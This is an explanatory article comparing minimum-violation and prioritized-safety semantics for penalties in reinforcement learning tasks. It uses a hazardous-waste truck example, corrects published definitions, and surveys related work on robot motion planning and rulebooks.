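# Minimum-violation and prioritized-safety semantics for penalty-based tasks in reinforcement learning

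## Tasks, labels and penalties in reinforcement learning

Minimum-violation semantics and prioritized-safety semantics are two ways of interpreting the penalties in a reinforcement learning task. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a penalty is a negative reward. Designers attach penalties to regions the agent should avoid, but this leaves open what the agent should do when every path to its goal crosses one. Under minimum-violation semantics, the agent enters as few undesired regions as possible and counts them all equally. Under prioritized-safety semantics, it gives priority to avoiding certain regions, then enters as few of the others as possible. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024) developed the distinction in *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* for agents that combine several learned tasks at run time.

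### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each move. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, as the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains. For instance, if the streets open to a truck depend on its cargo, the truck's location alone is not a sufficient state. Either the state must also include the cargo, or each kind of cargo must be treated as a separate task.

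*Lecture 1* of Zhao's reinforcement learning course uses a three-by-three grid. The agent can move up, right, down or left, or stay where it is. The target is the bottom right corner, and two cells are forbidden: the one just above the target and the bottom left corner. The reward is +1 for reaching the target, −1 for entering a forbidden cell or bumping into the edge, and 0 for every other move. Zhao prefers penalizing the agent for entering forbidden cells to walling them off, which would leave the agent in place when it tried to enter. Allowing entry is the more general and harder case. It is also the relevant one here, because a penalty for entering a cell can only affect the agent's behaviour if the agent is able to enter it.

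A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. From the top left corner of Zhao's grid, a path that avoids both forbidden cells has a return of 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and a path through the bottom left corner has a return of 0 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. In the middle cell of the left column, moving right has a Q-value of 1 and moving down into the forbidden corner has a Q-value of 0, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards and stops at the target. An agent that knows the best attainable Q-values doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

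These rewards do not favour short paths over long ones. An exercise in the textbook chapter describes a maze robot that receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and that shows no improvement after a while because a slow escape earns the same return as a fast one. One remedy is to add a small negative reward for every step. The other is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies each reward by γ for every step of delay, so that the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. Discounting shrinks distant penalties in the same proportion, which will be a problem later. The truck example below uses a negative reward per step and no discounting.

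The step penalty also determines how long a detour the agent will take to avoid another penalty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1 and entering a forbidden cell adds a further −1. The agent will then take up to nine extra steps to avoid the cell, is indifferent at ten, and goes through the cell if the detour is longer. Zhao remarks that only the relative values of rewards matter, so changing +1 and −1 to +2 and 0 leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true in Zhao's setting, where the agent continues to collect reward after reaching the target, but not when runs end at the goal. In that case, adding 0.2 to every reward would change the step reward from −0.1 to +0.1, and the agent would do best to delay reaching the goal.

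An environment is deterministic if each action in each state has exactly one result, and stochastic if an action may have several, each with a probability. Zhao's grid is deterministic, but it would be stochastic if a gust of wind sometimes blew the agent off course. The textbook chapter gives a stochastic example in which a can-collecting robot may search for cans on a low battery. Sometimes the battery runs flat and the robot needs rescuing, which brings a penalty of 3. In a stochastic environment the agent maximizes the expected return, which weights each penalty by its probability. A fixed policy in a deterministic environment either takes a truck through a residential zone or doesn't, whereas in a stochastic environment it does so with some probability. The proofs of Leahy and colleagues cover only deterministic environments.

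### Labels and task formulas

A state in an MDP is only a location or a set of sensor readings. To refer to states in a task, designers add a labelling function, which gives each state a set of properties, possibly empty. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) states in its definitions that a task specification can refer to events in the MDP only through these labels. For example, a task on a map cannot mention schools unless designers have labelled them.

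Leahy and colleagues use an autonomous waste truck as their running example. The truck collects waste from residential and commercial zones and delivers it to plants that process trash, recycling, hazardous waste or some combination of these. It must avoid residential zones when it carries hazardous waste but enter them on other trips, so the designers cannot treat these zones as permanent obstacles. The labels are T (trash), Rec (recycling), H (hazardous waste), C (commercial) and R (residential), and a plant that takes both trash and hazardous waste has the label {T, H}.

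Conventions differ on when the agent produces a label. In the more usual one, which *Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2025) follows, every state on a path puts out its label at every step. Leahy and colleagues have the agent produce a label only when the label changes, and the start of a run always counts as empty. A truck that crosses two adjoining residential cells, then a stretch of road, and then arrives at the plant produces the sequence

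∅, R, ∅, ∅, {T, H}

where ∅ stands for "nothing". The second residential cell adds nothing because its label is the same as that of the cell before. The count is therefore a count of entries. Crossing a residential zone ten cells deep produces one R, and clipping the corner of a zone twice produces two. This is a substantive choice: a designer who worries about how long hazardous waste spends near people's homes would be better served by the step-by-step convention.

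A task is a Boolean formula over the labels, built with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). A run satisfies the formula if the last non-empty label it produced makes the formula true, regardless of earlier labels. The truck's delivery task is T ∧ H, which the label {T, H} makes true and {T, Rec} does not. An earlier version of the work, *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023), also gives a simpler description, in which a run satisfies the task if it terminates in a region with the right property. The definition and the simpler description agree for a truck that stops at the plant, but they differ for one that enters the plant, leaves and parks on an unlabelled road. That truck satisfies the task under the definition but not under the simpler description.

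A run follows a pure path if it produces exactly one non-empty label and that label satisfies the formula. The truck above did not follow a pure path, because it produced the label R on the way. The definition does not depend on length, so a pure path may be much longer than an impure one.

A commercial zone can spoil a path even when nobody has forbidden the zone. Leahy and colleagues take this idea from planning with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In such planning, a single trip is often one stage of a longer plan, and an automaton tracks the stages by the labels it receives. A stray label can move the automaton into the wrong stage, so a designer who does not yet know the longer plan at training time has reason to prefer trips that produce no stray labels. Minimum violation and prioritized safety differ only where no path free of stray labels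 exists.

### Two meanings of "not"

Suppose the dispatcher adds the safety rule to the delivery task and writes T ∧ H ∧ ¬R, or "trash and hazardous waste and not residential". In English, this could mean either going to a plant outside residential zones or avoiding residential zones on the way to the plant.

In the framework that Leahy and colleagues extend, the formula is only about where the plant stands. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that share one environment and differ only in the reward for ending at each goal. In their grid experiments a goal ends the run only if the agent chooses to stay in it, so the agent can pass over a goal without consequence. They define "not" on these final rewards and leave the rewards along the way unchanged. The final reward for "not M" is the highest possible reward plus the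 lowest, minus the reward for M. If the highest is 2 and the lowest is −0.1, the same as for an ordinary step, then in the task "residential" stopping in a residential zone earns 2 and stopping at any other goal earns −0.1. In "not residential" the zone earns 2 − 0.1 − 2 = −0.1, and the other goals earn 2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.

Leahy and colleagues call this reachability-only semantics. Only the place where the agent stops matters, and "not residential" means "do not stop there". Under these rules, an agent produces a label only at the end of its run, so every run has exactly one non-empty label and every successful run is trivially pure.

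Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, proved that with two possible final rewards and deterministic moves, a task in this framework amounts to the set of goals it rewards. "Not" takes the complement of a set, and "and" takes the intersection of two. In the truck example, if the only goal that satisfies T ∧ H is one plant outside the residential zones, then intersecting it with all the non-residential goals gives the same plant. T ∧ H and T ∧ H ∧ ¬R are then the same task with the same rewards, so no learning method could produce different behaviour for the two.

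This meaning of "not" works well for choosing among goals, such as picking up any object that is not blue, but it is wrong for a truck full of hazardous waste. One fix is to add the cargo to the state and forbid residential zones whenever the cargo is hazardous. Leahy and colleagues agree that this would work in such a simple case, but each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of states.

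Temporal logic removes the ambiguity by having separate operators for "eventually" (F) and "always" (G). *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such specifications, defines "eventually" as holding at least once in the future and "always" as holding at every step from now on. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses both operators to separate the two meanings in a task where a robot must eventually reach a button that is not in a blue region and must always stay out of blue regions. A skill learned only for reaching buttons would take the robot through any blue region on its path. For the truck, the choice is between F(T ∧ H ∧ ¬R) and F(T ∧ H) ∧ G¬R. Another operator is "until" (U), defined in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025). Under that definition, ¬R U (T ∧ H) requires the truck to reach the plant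 and to be outside R at every step before it does, but does not restrict the truck once it has arrived.

A run either satisfies such a formula or does not. If every road to the plant crosses a residential zone, no run satisfies G¬R, and the formula does not distinguish a run with one crossing from a run with five. It also does not cover commercial zones. Penalties can rank the imperfect runs, but someone has to decide what the ranking should be.

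### The truck and its two routes

A small map adapted from the waste truck example of Leahy and colleagues illustrates the decision. The truck carries trash and hazardous waste. It has to reach the plant labelled {T, H} and should avoid residential zones, so its formula is T ∧ H ∧ ¬R. Labelled zones surround the depot so that no pure path exists. The example compares two routes. Each zone on them is one cell wide, so entering it takes one step. The routes and their figures are invented for illustration and do not come from Leahy and colleagues.

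| | Unlabelled steps | Zones entered on the way | Non-empty labels produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 5 | one residential | R, {T, H} |
| Route 2 | 12 | one commercial, one recycling | C, Rec, {T, H} |

Both routes end at the right plant, which is not residential, so both satisfy the formula as written. Under reachability-only semantics, they differ only in their number of steps. At 0.1 per step, the total penalty is 0.6 for Route 1 and 1.4 for Route 2, and the reward at the plant is the same. The agent therefore takes Route 1, as it would if the formula omitted ¬R.

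Route 1 is shorter than Route 2 and produces one stray label instead of two, but that label is the R named in the safety rule. It is therefore unclear whether the dispatcher should prefer Route 1.

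## Minimum violation: counting every undesired region alike

Minimum violation treats every stray label as equally bad. Among the routes that reach the goal, the dispatcher should prefer the one that produces the fewest stray labels.

### The definition and its missing condition

Let N(x) be the number of non-empty labels that a run x produces. As Leahy and colleagues print the definition, x is a minimum-violation path for a formula φ if it meets three conditions:

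- x satisfies φ;
- N(x) is greater than 1;
- no run x′ has N(x′) < N(x).

No run can meet all three. A truck that never leaves the depot produces no non-empty labels, so its run has N = 0 and beats every run that the second condition admits. The definition lacks the condition that the rival run x′ must also satisfy φ. This is evidently a slip, because the authors' description in words covers only paths that reach a satisfying state. The 2023 version by Leahy and colleagues has the same gap. The rival must also start where x starts, or a run that begins next to the plant would disqualify every run from the depot. With both repairs, x is a minimum-violation path if

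x satisfies φ, N(x) > 1, and N(x′) ≥ N(x) for every run x′ that starts in the same state and satisfies φ.

The condition N(x) > 1 separates minimum-violation paths from pure paths. If a pure path exists, there is a satisfying run with N = 1, so no run can be a minimum-violation path. An agent with minimum-violation semantics therefore takes a pure path if it can and a minimum-violation path otherwise.

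For the truck, N is 2 on Route 1 (R, then the plant) and 3 on Route 2 (C, Rec, then the plant), so it takes Route 1 and drives its hazardous waste through the residential zone. Length matters only between routes with the same count, where the step penalty favours the shorter one.

The ¬R in the dispatcher's formula has no effect either, since it still restricts only the final label, and the count treats R like any other stray label. Minimum violation still differs from reachability-only semantics. If there were a 40-step bypass free of labelled zones, a minimum-violation truck would use it, while a reachability-only truck would stay on Route 1. But the minimum-violation truck avoids homes only as much as it avoids shops, even on days when it carries no hazardous waste. Leahy and colleagues show the consequence in a small grid with the task A ∧ B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D, where some starting cells have no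 pure path. The best minimum-violation policy goes through region D although the formula negates D.

### Goal, ranking and unit of count

The definition puts reaching the goal ahead of avoiding violations, does not rank the violations, and counts entries. The table shows how each of these three choices affects the truck. Two rows are variations on Route 1. In one, a closed level crossing holds the truck for ten extra steps inside the residential zone. In the other, the zone is ten cells deep.

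| Trip | Reaches the plant | Undesired zones entered | Undesired cells crossed | Steps spent in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Route 1 with a ten-step wait | yes | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Route 1 with a deep zone | yes | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Route 2 | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staying at the depot | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying at the depot has the lowest count in every column, and it is excluded only because the definition compares runs that satisfy the task. Reaching the goal takes priority over any number of violations, so if the only road to the plant crossed twenty residential zones, the truck would cross all twenty. In the 2023 version, Leahy and colleagues write that their policies "prioritize liveness", where liveness means eventually reaching the goal.

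Route 1 has one grave violation, a residential entry, while Route 2 has two trivial ones, both commercial entries. Route 1 is better under a flat count because it has fewer violations. Either a larger weight or strict priority can make the residential entry matter more, but the two methods can rank routes differently. If a residential entry counts as three commercial ones, Route 2 is better than Route 1, with a total of 2 against 3, but a route through four commercial zones would be worse than Route 1. Under strict priority, any route that avoids residential zones is better than Route 1, however many commercial zones it enters.

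For the truck that waits, the result depends on whether we count entries, steps or cells. If we count entries, waiting adds nothing, and the truck still does better than Route 2. If we count steps, it does worse than Route 2, with 11 against 2. Counting cells also adds nothing for waiting, but it penalizes the deep zone. The right unit depends on the harm. Entries suit a harm that happens on arrival, such as setting off an alarm, and steps suit one that depends on time, such as exposure to fumes.

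The reward function that Leahy and colleagues wrote to enforce the definition does not clearly match it on this point. Their labels appear only when the agent enters a zone, but the penalty in the reward depends on the state the agent moves into. Read literally, the reward function penalizes the agent again for each further step inside a zone. This makes no difference when every zone is one cell wide, but with the deep zone, Route 1 is better under the definition and Route 2 is better under a per-step penalty. Penalizing only moves on which the label changes would restore the match, and a reward that depends on both the old and the new state can do this.

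Violations can also be measured by severity. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, plan for a car that has to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two of their example manoeuvres cross the lane boundary by the same maximum distance, but only one returns to the lane afterwards. Measuring magnitude alone gives both the same score, while measuring duration alone cannot distinguish a slight departure from a wide one that lasts as long. They therefore add the two measures, with a weight that the designer sets.

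### What the phrase meant in 2013

Robotics researchers used the phrase "minimum violation" long before 2024, usually for planning problems with priorities. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) consider a robot that cannot satisfy all of its temporal-logic formulas at once. Each formula has a reward, and the planner looks for the path whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward. Testing every subset of n formulas could take 2ⁿ searches, so they build a single automaton with the rewards as weights and search it once.

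In this scheme the goal is one formula among others, and the planner may leave it unsatisfied. Suppose the truck has four formulas worth 1 each: deliver the waste, never enter R, never enter C, and never enter Rec. Route 1 and staying at the depot each satisfy three, so they tie, while Route 2 satisfies two. Raising the reward for delivery to 10 makes Route 1 the better choice. The scheme also counts each broken rule once, however often the truck breaks it, so entering five residential zones is penalized no more than entering one.

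The choice of rewards can also produce a strict ranking. If the i-th of n formulas has the reward 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, each formula outweighs all later ones together. With four formulas, the rewards are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. The paper's example is a simulated rescue mission with three captured units and three vehicles. Each rescue is worth 10, as is following each of two rules about the order of the pickups, and each vehicle that survives and returns to base is worth 1. The layout makes it impossible to rescue everyone, and any plan that completes the most important parts of the mission loses a vehicle. The best plan earned 32. It brought back two units and sacrificed one aerial vehicle in an attack on a guard.

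A second line of work from the same year requires the vehicle to reach its goal. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) introduced MVRRT\*, a planner that grows a tree of possible vehicle motions from randomly sampled states. It extends the approach of *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) from a fixed discrete map to continuous motion. Among trajectories that reach the goal, MVRRT\* minimizes a quantity called the level of unsafety, and it uses travel time only to break ties.

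The level of unsafety is defined by erasing parts of the run:

1. For a single rule, find the cheapest set of states to erase so that the rest of the run obeys the rule. Each erased state costs its duration multiplied by the rule's priority number.
2. For a class of rules, add up the costs of the rules in it.
3. For several classes in order of importance, list the totals in that order and compare the lists lexicographically. The first total decides, and the next one matters only in a tie.

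Suppose each step of the truck takes one minute and every rule has priority number 1. The first class contains the rule against residential zones, and the second contains the rules against commercial and recycling zones. Route 1 obeys the rules if one minute in R is erased, so its level is (1, 0). Route 2 needs two minutes erased, both for second-class rules, so its level is (0, 2). The truck takes Route 2 because its first entry is smaller. The ten-step wait would raise Route 1 to (11, 0). If all three rules shared one class, the levels would be 1 for Route 1, 2 for Route 2 and 11 for Route 1 with the wait, and the truck would take Route 1 without waiting. A flat count is thus a special case of the 2013 definition, except that the unit is time.

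Erasing also works for rules about sequences. Suppose the rule is "after a residential zone, enter no other zone before the plant", and a run produces R, C, Rec and then {T, H}, with a minute in each zone. The run obeys the rule if we erase C and Rec, which removes two minutes, or only R, which removes one. The level is the smaller number, 1.

Reyes Castro and colleagues applied this to a simulated car with three classes of road rules. Staying off the sidewalk had the highest priority, followed by not crossing a solid centre line. The third class covered driving in the correct direction and not crossing a dotted line. The planner rejects any motion that touches an obstacle, so obstacle avoidance was not a rule the car could break. In one test, an early solution crossed a solid line twice and had the level (0, 2, 48.1). With more computing time, the planner found a solution with one crossing,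 at (0, 1, 25.17). This solution would have ranked higher even if its last number had been in the thousands.

These experiments also show how much the unit of count affects behaviour. The planner penalized driving in the wrong direction by duration, but penalized crossing a line once per crossing. With only the sidewalk and direction rules in force, the car returned to its own lane after each obstacle, which kept its time in the wrong lane low. The designers then added the dotted-line rule with a priority number of 10. Weaving now scored 87.4 and staying in the wrong lane past both obstacles scored 84.1, so the car stayed in the wrong lane. It lingered like the truck in the earlier example, but here the designers wanted this behaviour because they regarded frequent lane changes as worse.

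The planner also ran on an autonomous golf cart on the campus of the National University of Singapore. The cart detected obstacles with laser range finders, took lanes and sidewalks from prepared maps, and drove at about 10 km/h while it planned. When a stalled car blocked its lane, it moved into the oncoming lane, overtook, and came back. Because of a curve in the road, the fastest path would have cut through the oncoming lane, so the cart came back because of the rules. The trial showed that the method can run in real time on a vehicle, but the paper reports no success rate or number of runs.

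In planning research, the meaning of "minimum violation" still includes priorities among rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines minimum-violation synthesis with a separate penalty for each rule, because rules "may not be equally important".

Halder and colleagues rank the goal, making progress, below avoiding collisions and above staying in lane. A car that overtakes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane therefore ranks above one that waits behind it, even though waiting breaks no lane rule. A car that collides ranks last. Leahy and colleagues cite neither of the 2013 planning papers, and their "minimum violation" does not include a ranking, although readers who come from robot planning may expect one.

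### When the goal itself is out of reach

Researchers applied minimum violation to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy, before the 2024 definition. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) studies robots whose task no policy can complete. In a typical task, a robot must keep visiting regions G₁, G₂ and G₃ without ever touching an obstacle, but obstacles enclose G₃.

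An automaton normally advances to the next stage of such a task only when the robot produces the right labels. Cai and colleagues relax it so that it can advance anyway, at a violation cost equal to the number of labels that would have to change. Suppose the truck's stage requires T ∧ H. The violation cost is 0 at the {T, H} plant, 1 at a {T, Rec} plant, where only H is missing, and 2 on an unlabelled road. It treats all labels alike, so it is a flat count of wrong or missing labels, whereas the 2024 definition adds 1 for a region however many properties the region has.

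The method then works in two stages. A path planner first finds a route that minimizes distance plus β times the violation cost, with β large enough that reducing violations takes priority over shortening the route. Cai and colleagues then cut this route into short trips and train a separate policy for each. A policy receives a reward for getting closer to the end of its trip than before, a larger one for arriving, and a negative one for hitting an obstacle. They leave the weighing of violations to the planner because a reward that mixes violations with progress creates a problem with several objectives, where the quality of the result is hard to control. Their guarantee of minimum violation therefore assumes that every trained policy completes its trip.

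The planner considers only collision-free motion, so the obstacles stay forbidden and the robot skips the enclosed region. The 2024 definition does the opposite for the truck, keeping the goal and relaxing the avoidance requirement. If the only {T, H} plant were closed off completely, the truck would have no minimum-violation path, since such a path has to satisfy the formula.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated quadrotor, where it learned better than the alternatives they tried. They also placed twelve goal regions at random in each environment and repeated this 50 times. The new method always found a plan, while their earlier method, which assumes that the task is feasible, found none when obstacles enclosed a goal. These trials tested planning, so they do not show how often a trained policy would carry out the plan.

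Later work on infeasible tasks has reintroduced preferences. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), users list the relaxations they would accept and attach a penalty to each. The planner relaxes the task only if it cannot be satisfied in full.

### Arguments for and against a flat count

The best argument for counting all labels alike applies when nobody knows the longer plan that a trip will serve. There is then no basis for treating one stray label as worse than another, so producing as few as possible is a sensible precaution.

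A flat count also requires little work from the designer. To rank regions, someone must compare homes with shops and shops with recycling plants, although the designer may leave some pairs unranked, as *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) allows. Numerical weights are harder still to set, and Halder and colleagues describe them as highly dependent on the scenario, easy to misinterpret and laborious to tune. A flat count also reduces training, because the penalties along the way are the same for every task. Leahy and colleagues can therefore compute "not residential" from tasks the agent has already learned, while a semantics that singles out residential zones needs extra training.

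Keeping the goal fixed helps when failing to arrive is itself harmful, as with a truck whose load cannot stay at the depot, but it also means the agent never turns back while any route exists, even when turning back would be safer. Halder and colleagues guard against a similar risk outside the planner. Because a minimum-violation manoeuvre breaks rules on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated checker approve it first. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Leahy and colleagues include no such step, so a designer who uses their semantics for a hazardous load would have to add one.

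A more basic objection is that the count depends on how someone drew the map. Route 2 loses because it produces C and Rec, labels that exist only because the truck needs them on other trips. If nobody had labelled commercial zones and recycling plants, Route 2 would be a pure path and the truck would take it. Adding labels for unrelated tasks can therefore send hazardous waste past people's homes. Boundaries also affect the count, since a road that splits one commercial zone into two turns one violation into two without changing the harm.

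The argument from ignorance also stops applying once the dispatcher writes ¬R, because the dispatcher then knows which label matters on this trip. A flat count cannot reflect that knowledge. Under it, one residential entry always scores better than two commercial ones, whatever the truck's load.

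## Prioritized safety: avoiding some regions before all others

Under prioritized safety, the dispatcher's ¬R affects the route. The truck first discards every route that enters a residential zone, then takes the remaining route with the fewest stray labels.

### The definition

Leahy and colleagues define the semantics in two steps. Besides the task formula φ, they use a bad formula φ_B, which is true in the regions to avoid. For the truck, φ is T ∧ H ∧ ¬R and φ_B is R.

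- A run x is a safety path if x satisfies φ and no finite prefix of x satisfies φ_B.
- A run x is a prioritized-safety path if x is a safety path and no safety path x′ has N(x′) < N(x).

A prefix is the part of a run up to some moment, and N is again the number of non-empty labels. Only the last non-empty label determines whether a prefix satisfies a formula, so the prefix of Route 1 that ends in the residential zone satisfies R, and Route 1 is not a safety path. Route 2 produces the labels C, Rec and {T, H}. None of these contains R, so Route 2 is a safety path with N = 3, and the truck takes it.

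The printed definition needs two small corrections. It asks only for "some" bad formula φ_B, so every successful run would qualify by avoiding a region that doesn't exist. The designer therefore has to fix φ_B beforehand. As with minimum violation, the comparison path x′ must also start where x starts. The 2023 definition by Leahy and colleagues had a larger problem. It was circular, because it defined a prioritized-safety path as the prioritized-safety path with the fewest labels. The 2024 version fixes this by comparing safety paths.

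The agent produces a label only when it enters a region. A truck that loads hazardous waste inside a residential zone can therefore drive out without producing the label R, and its trip can still be a safety path.

The upper level takes absolute priority over the lower level, which gives equal weight to everything it counts. If the map also labels hospitals and the dispatcher forgets to include that label in the bad formula, a hospital counts the same as a shop.

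### Where the two semantics agree and where they part

How the semantics compare depends on two numbers. Let m be the smallest N among all runs from the truck's position that satisfy the task, and let s be the smallest N among those that also avoid bad regions. The second group is part of the first, so s is at least m.

| From the truck's position | Minimum violation | Prioritized safety |
|---|---|---|
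| A pure path exists (m = s = 1) | a pure path | a pure path |
| No pure path, s = m | any route with m labels, even through a bad region | a route with m labels that avoids bad regions |
| No pure path, s > m | a route through a bad region | a route with s labels that avoids bad regions |
| Every route enters a bad region | a route with m labels | undefined |

The first row assumes that the goal is not bad, which the ¬R in the formula guarantees. The truck example falls in the third row, with m = 2 and s = 3. Adding a route with twenty unlabelled steps and one commercial zone would move it to the second row. This route ties with Route 1 at N = 2. A minimum-violation truck still takes Route 1 because it is shorter, but a prioritized-safety truck takes the new route.

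Leahy and colleagues built a pair of small grids. In one, region E is one cell smaller than in the other and a pure path exists from every cell, so both semantics should give the same behaviour, apart from ties. In the other grid, some cells have no pure path. There, the best minimum-violation policy goes through the negated region D, while a prioritized-safety policy trained on ¬C ∧ ¬D as one prohibition goes through E instead. The policies are optimal, so the difference comes from the semantics rather than imperfect training.

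### When every path enters a bad region

Suppose roadworks close Route 2, and the only other road to the plant crosses three residential zones. No safety path exists, so no run meets the definition.

Leahy and colleagues' verbal descriptions do not settle the case. In 2023, they wrote that without a pure path, a prioritized-safety path "may sacrifice reachability in order to satisfy safety goals". This conflicts with their definition, since a run that gives up the goal does not satisfy φ. It also allows the sacrifice too early, because a truck with no pure path may still have a route like Route 2. In 2024, they dropped that sentence and wrote that these paths "completely avoid" certain regions. But in their list of contributions they also wrote of "minimally entering" bad states, which implies that the agent sometimes enters them.

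There are three possible answers:

- Refuse the task. The truck stays at the depot.
- Enter as few bad regions as possible. The truck takes Route 1, with one residential entry instead of three.
- Weigh the entry against the goal. If delivery is worth 10 and each residential entry costs 4, the truck accepts up to two entries. It takes Route 1, but would stay at the depot if only the road with three zones were open.

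Refusing a task makes sense only if doing nothing is safe. It may be safe to leave the load at the depot, but a car at speed can't safely do nothing. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, therefore uses no concept of infeasibility. The car must choose the least terrible outcome even when every outcome is terrible.

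They tested this by feeding their car's planner two simulated vehicles that appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, approaching at 1 m/s. The car was moving at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, which gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed.

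Weighing, unlike the other two answers, requires specifying how many residential entries a delivery is worth. Leaving the question open lets the size of the penalties determine what the trained agent does. The proof by Leahy and colleagues that combined policies behave correctly also assumes that a path free of bad regions exists. Without one, a combined policy may move back and forth forever, which fits none of the three answers.

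### Rulebooks: more than two levels

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation. Each rule is a function that gives every outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The designer may rank one rule above another, rank them equally, or leave them unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) describes this as compensation, where an improvement on a more important rule makes up for a loss on a less important one. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, the result is the lexicographic order that MVRRT\* uses.

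If the truck's residential rule ranks above the commercial and recycling rules, Route 2 is better than Route 1 because it violates the residential rule less, even though it violates both lower rules more. Even when the commercial and recycling rules have equal rank, a route with two commercial entries cannot be compared with a route with one recycling entry until the designer merges the two rules, for instance by adding their scores. Minimum violation merges all the label rules in this way, and prioritized safety merges all except the bad ones.

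The three answers to the case without a clean route now differ only in where the designer puts one further rule, "deliver the waste":

- If it ranks just below the residential rule, the truck refuses.
- If it ranks above the residential rule, the truck delivers with as few residential entries as possible.
- If the designer merges it with the residential rule in a weighted sum, the weights decide.

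Under all three rulebooks, the truck takes a prioritized-safety path whenever one exists, because such a path scores zero on both rules. If delivery also ranked below the commercial and recycling rules, the truck would stay at the depot whenever no pure path existed, which is the literal reading of the 2023 sentence.

Censi and colleagues illustrate unranked rules with an overtaking manoeuvre. A car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room. The most important rule is not to get stuck, and the least important is to keep the path short. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, but are unranked relative to each other. Both ways of passing are therefore better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. The car would squeeze past if lane keeping were ranked above clearance, and cross the boundary if clearance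 were ranked higher.

Censi and colleagues also proved that ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all others never reverses a strict preference already in a rulebook. This partly answers the objection that labels drawn for other trips distort a flat count. Adding shops to the map cannot make Route 1 preferable to Route 2 as long as the shops' labels rank below R. New labels can still change the choice between two clean routes.

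In 2019 the company's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in about a dozen ranked groups.

### A planner with twelve ranked rules

Halder and colleagues' 2026 planner handles rules ranked in a single order of priority. It takes over when an ordinary planner cannot satisfy every rule and repairing the trajectory also fails. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as speed and distance should behave over time. The logic gives each trajectory a number for how far it satisfies or violates a rule, and the planner uses the size of the violation as the cost.

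The planner then turns the ranked list of costs into one number. It sorts each cost into a few levels, with 0 for no violation, and gives each rule its own block of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, collision has one violation level and needs one digit, progress has six and needs three, and lane keeping has three and needs two. The score is therefore

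32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping.

Overtaking and returning to the lane has the levels (0, 1, 1) and a score of 5. Waiting behind the vehicle has the levels (0, 5, 0) and a score of 20, and colliding has the levels (1, 4, 0) and a score of 48. Without a collision, the score is at most 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, so a collision always ranks last.

The planner searches for a low score, starting with a guess at the steering and acceleration for the next three seconds. It draws 1,000 random variations, simulates and scores each one, and averages them into a new guess, giving more weight to the lower-scoring ones. It does this for 20 rounds, with smaller variations and fewer samples as it goes on, and returns the best trajectory it found. This works even though the score jumps from level to level, but a finite sample can miss the best trajectory.

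Halder and colleagues first tested the search on 10,000 small artificial problems whose optimum they could compute. Its score averaged 0.26% above the optimum, compared with 4.13% for the search without their changes. They then used 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a benchmark collection of traffic situations, with twelve ranked rules. The usual lexicographic method, which optimizes one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while optimizing the next, found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. It took 4.9 seconds on average, while the new planner took 0.38 seconds. Where both succeeded, their solutions were almost equally good.

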